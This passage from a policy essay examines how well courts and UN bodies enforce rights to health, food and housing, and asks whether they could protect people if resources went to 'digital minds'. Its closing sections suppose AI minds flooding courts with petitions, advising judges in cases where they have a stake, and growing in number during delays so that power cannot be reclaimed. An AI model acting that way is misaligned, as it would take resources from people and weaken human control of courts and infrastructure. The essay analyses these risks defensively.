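The Constitutional Court responded that July with ruling T-760, which covered the whole health system. Poorer Colombians had a smaller package of benefits than people with formal jobs, and the Court ordered the government to equalize the two. The government did so by 2012. People still had to sue for care they were legally entitled to, and the annual number of health petitions later exceeded 200,000.

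The law professor David Landau argued in 2012 that individual petitions mainly help the middle class, who are more likely to know their rights and to have a doctor willing to prescribe an expensive drug. A judge who orders that drug for one patient also does not see who loses when the insurer pays for it. Orders that change a whole programme are more likely to reach the poor.

This problem could become much worse if digital minds had the same right to sue. They could draft and file a great many petitions in the time a sick person takes to file one. A system that helps whoever asks first would then move resources to digital minds, even if every judge applied the law correctly.

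### Whether constitutional rights change spending or outcomes

In *Rights without Resources* (2017), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested whether constitutional rights to education and health increase public spending on them. Using data on the constitutions of nearly 200 countries, they compared changes in spending in countries that adopted these rights with changes in countries that did not. Adopting the rights was not associated with a statistically significant or substantial increase in spending.

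This test can miss a court's effect, because a court can redirect a budget without enlarging it. The average also combines countries where people can enforce these rights in court with countries where they cannot. Hiroaki Matsuura looked at deaths instead, in a 2013 study of 157 countries from 1970 to 2007. He found that infant and child mortality fell after countries adopted a constitutional right to health, and fell more in well-governed democracies. But countries often write new constitutions when they become more democratic, which makes the effect of the right hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

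In *Courting Social Justice* (2008), Varun Gauri and Daniel Brinks concluded that litigation in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa might have prevented tens of thousands of deaths and improved millions of lives. In a 2014 study of the same countries, they found that it had helped the poor most in India and South Africa, where courts changed policies for large groups, and much less in Brazil and Indonesia. Their estimates depend on how much of each improvement they attribute to the courts rather than to the accompanying campaigns.

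The studies conflict less than they first appear to. Writing a right into a constitution does little on average, but judges can achieve a lot when an organised group brings the case, the remedy covers everyone affected and somebody checks that officials carry it out. None of the studies tested whether such rights stop a government from making deep cuts.

### Complaints under the Optional Protocol

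People who lose in their own courts may be able to complain to the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The UN General Assembly created this procedure in December 2008 by adopting an Optional Protocol to the ICESCR. The aim, as Chenwi (2009), in *Correcting the historical asymmetry between rights*, explains, was to give victims access to international remedies like those for violations of civil and political rights. A complaint proceeds as follows:

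1. The victim first uses the available remedies at home, and normally complains within a year of the final decision there.
2. The Committee may ask the state to prevent irreparable harm in the meantime, for example by postponing an eviction.
3. It decides whether it can hear the complaint and, if so, whether the state's conduct was reasonable.
4. The state must give the decision "due consideration" and reply in writing within six months, under the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *Working methods concerning the Committee’s follow-up to Views under the Optional Protocol*.

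The General Assembly adopted the protocol unanimously, but few governments have accepted it. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *ICESCR Extraterritorial obligations* counted 24 parties in April 2020, compared with 116 for the equivalent ICCPR procedure. UN Geneva reported that by February 2026 the number had risen to 31 of the Covenant's 173 parties. *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, in the Dutch government database Verdragenbank, does not list the United States, China, Russia or India as parties. Only Belgium, El Salvador, Finland, Portugal and San Marino also let the Committee investigate grave or systematic violations on its own initiative.

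The Committee's results come from its official report for 2024 and a statement by one of its members in February 2026:

| Outcome | September 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 18 | 22 |
| No violation | 3 | 3 |
| Inadmissible | 27 | 31 |
| Discontinued | 123 | 180 |
| Pending | 188 | 182 |

Complainants won 22 of the 25 cases that the Committee decided on the merits, but about three-quarters of all closed cases ended without a ruling. In some of these, the family had found a home or received social housing. In others, the Committee had lost contact with the family, so the discontinued cases cannot all count as successes.

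The procedure has also covered a narrow range of cases. Of the 145 decisions up to 2024 that GI-ESCR lists, 133 concern Spain, mainly over evictions. Its table of the main right in each case has no entry for food or water. The Committee has therefore had little opportunity to apply its strict position on the minimum core to someone a government has left hungry or thirsty.

A complaint can also take years. A Spanish family that complained about an eviction in June 2019 received a decision in February 2025, according to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The shortage of money makes delays worse. In the Committee's *Closing of session* (2026), the chair could not confirm the dates of the next session. She also said that 21 states had never submitted their first report on how they apply the Covenant, and that 15 of those reports were more than ten years late.

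### Whether states complied with the Committee

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2020) assessed three cases. In the first, a Spanish woman had lost the chance to contest a foreclosure because the court notified her only by public notice. The Committee closed the case after finding Spain's response "largely satisfactory".

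In the second case, Ecuador had refused a pension to Marcia Trujillo Calero, an unpaid domestic worker who had paid contributions for years. After the Committee ruled for her, the government offered $272 a month and $2,500 in compensation. She said her losses exceeded $20,000, and the Committee kept the case open. The Committee also found that Italy had not yet carried out its recommendations in a case about consent to fertility treatment. In 2024 it assessed Belgium's response to an eviction case and found that Belgium had taken only some initial action. Four cases are too few for a reliable compliance rate, but they suggest that states correct procedures more readily than they take on open-ended costs.

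Spain's housing cases show the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Ben Djazia and Bellili v. Spain*, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2017) held that Spain should have done more to rehouse a couple and their two children who had lost their rented home. Warwick's *Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2018) called this the Committee's strongest finding yet against a retrogressive measure, because the authorities had sold thousands of public homes despite desperate need. According to Housing Rights Watch, campaigners were still asking for a housing plan three years after the Committee told Spain to draw one up. Spain passed a national housing law in 2023, but Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Spain 2025* reports that thousands of evictions continued, mostly for economic reasons.

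Finland's record on Sámi rights is also mixed. While *J.T. and Others* was pending, the government cited a new mining law with stricter permit conditions and said it was strengthening its duty to consult. The Sámi Parliament expected the October 2024 decisions to change both pending permits and the law. It counted ten UN findings against Finland in about five years, six of them on Sámi matters. Three of the six concerned the Sámi Parliament's electoral roll, and Finland's parliament did not reform the law on the roll until 2025, about six years after the first of the three. Finland took this long over a voting register even though it is a wealthy democracy with independent courts, so a government determined to keep a mine or data centre could take much longer.

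### Regional rulings after judgment

Regional courts issue binding judgments, but governments often carry out only the easier parts. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights supervises each case until the state has done everything the court ordered. According to its annual reports, it had closed fewer than a fifth of its cases on that basis by the early 2020s. That figure understates what victims received, since one unfinished measure keeps a case open. A 2010 study led by Fernando Basch examined 462 remedies from the Inter-American system and found that states had fully carried out 36%, partly carried out 14% and not carried out half. States paid money much more often than they prosecuted those responsible.

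Court orders to return land take longer to carry out than orders to pay money. Paraguay had three years to return the Sawhoyamaxa community's land after the 2006 judgment, but it passed the necessary expropriation law only in 2014, after members of the community had moved back onto the land without permission. In *Lhaka Honhat*, the Inter-American Court gave Argentina up to six years from 2020 to complete the collective title and move the settlers. The communities complained of slow progress and continued logging.

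The African cases have gone worse:

- **Endorois:** Kenya set up a task force in 2014, more than four years after the African Commission's decision, and gave the community no seat on it. The task force did not return the land.
- **Ogiek:** in November 2023, more than a year after the African Court had ordered Kenya to give the Ogiek title to their land, officials demolished the homes of hundreds of them in the Mau Forest.
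- **Ogoni:** ten years after *SERAC*, the UN Environment Programme found that one Ogoni community was drinking well water with more than 900 times the recommended limit of benzene, which causes cancer. It estimated that restoring the region could take 25 to 30 years.

The rulings still gave the communities a legal claim that later governments could not easily deny, and campaigners used the rulings for years. But the land transfer removes everything its victims live from, and a recognised claim would not replace it. They would need an order that stopped the land clearance at the start.

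### Consent, withdrawal and the veto

International courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and the state can often withdraw that consent. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire withdrew the declarations that had let individuals sue them directly in the African Court. Burundi and the Philippines left the International Criminal Court while its prosecutor was examining killings in their countries. The Court can still prosecute crimes committed while a state was a member. The Philippines surrendered its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to the Court in 2025, six years after leaving.

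The Covenants are harder to leave because neither contains a withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave the ICCPR in 1997, the Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. But a state may leave the ICESCR's complaints procedure. It would still be bound by the Covenant, though victims could no longer bring complaints against it under that procedure.

The UN Security Council can enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. After Nicaragua won a case in 1986 over American support for armed rebels, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. It had already ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 2014, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to refer the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court.

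A powerful state can also pressure judges. President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in February 2025, partly because of its warrants over Gaza. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the Court's judges and prosecutors. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that he could no longer use most bank cards. The Court did not withdraw the warrants, but the sanctions show how much an international judge can depend on services from the country imposing them.

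### A transfer by the most powerful state or company

If the United States carried out the budget transfer, its residents could not take a complaint to either Covenant committee, and the American veto would block enforcement by the Security Council. Residents would depend mainly on American law, which offers limited help. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the Supreme Court let Maryland cap a family's welfare payments even though larger families needed more. Some state constitutions go further. New York's, for example, requires the state to support the needy.

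Other governments could still put pressure on a state that was starving people to run digital minds. Advanced computer chips depend on factories and equipment in several countries, and a group of those countries could restrict the state's supplies. They would be more likely to act if the transfer also threatened their own access to food, power or minerals. If only the state's own residents suffered, the record gives little reason to expect outside help.

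Rights are easier to enforce against a company than against a powerful state, because a company needs permits, customers and electricity. In 2021 a Dutch appeal court held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for oil spills in the Niger Delta, in a case four farmers had brought in 2008. Two of them had died before the ruling. Shell agreed in 2022 to pay €15 million to the affected communities. A data centre also cannot move quickly, so a government that controls the local power supply can enforce an order against it within hours, though the company's best protection would be a government that did not want to give the order.

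### When courts and governments depend on digital minds

All the successful cases depended on people who could make it hard for a government to refuse. Indian campaigners could embarrass politicians who had to face voters, and Latvian officials were willing to carry out a judgment against their own government. Amartya Sen has argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because governments that let people starve expect to lose office.

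*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled most of these roles, a government would lose much less by ignoring hungry residents. The legal right to food would be unchanged, but strikes and tax revolts would no longer help anyone enforce it.

Dependence could also make an order impossible to carry out. Suppose digital minds run a country's electricity grid, hospitals and courts. An order to return electricity to households might require shutting down the systems that deliver it. If digital minds also advised the judge, they would have a stake in the result, and human judges normally have to withdraw from cases in which they have a stake. The International Criminal Court has begun to deal with a milder form of dependence. In 2025 it decided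 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, after the sanctions had raised fears that an American supplier could cut it off.

Delay would favour the digital minds. The Sawhoyamaxa won their case but then waited eight years for a law to return their land. In that time, a company could create an enormous digital population that needed the disputed electricity. If those minds had rights, a court could no longer return the electricity without harming them. Residents would need an emergency order before the new minds started running, issued by judges who could work without digital minds. They would also need officials able to disconnect a data centre by hand.
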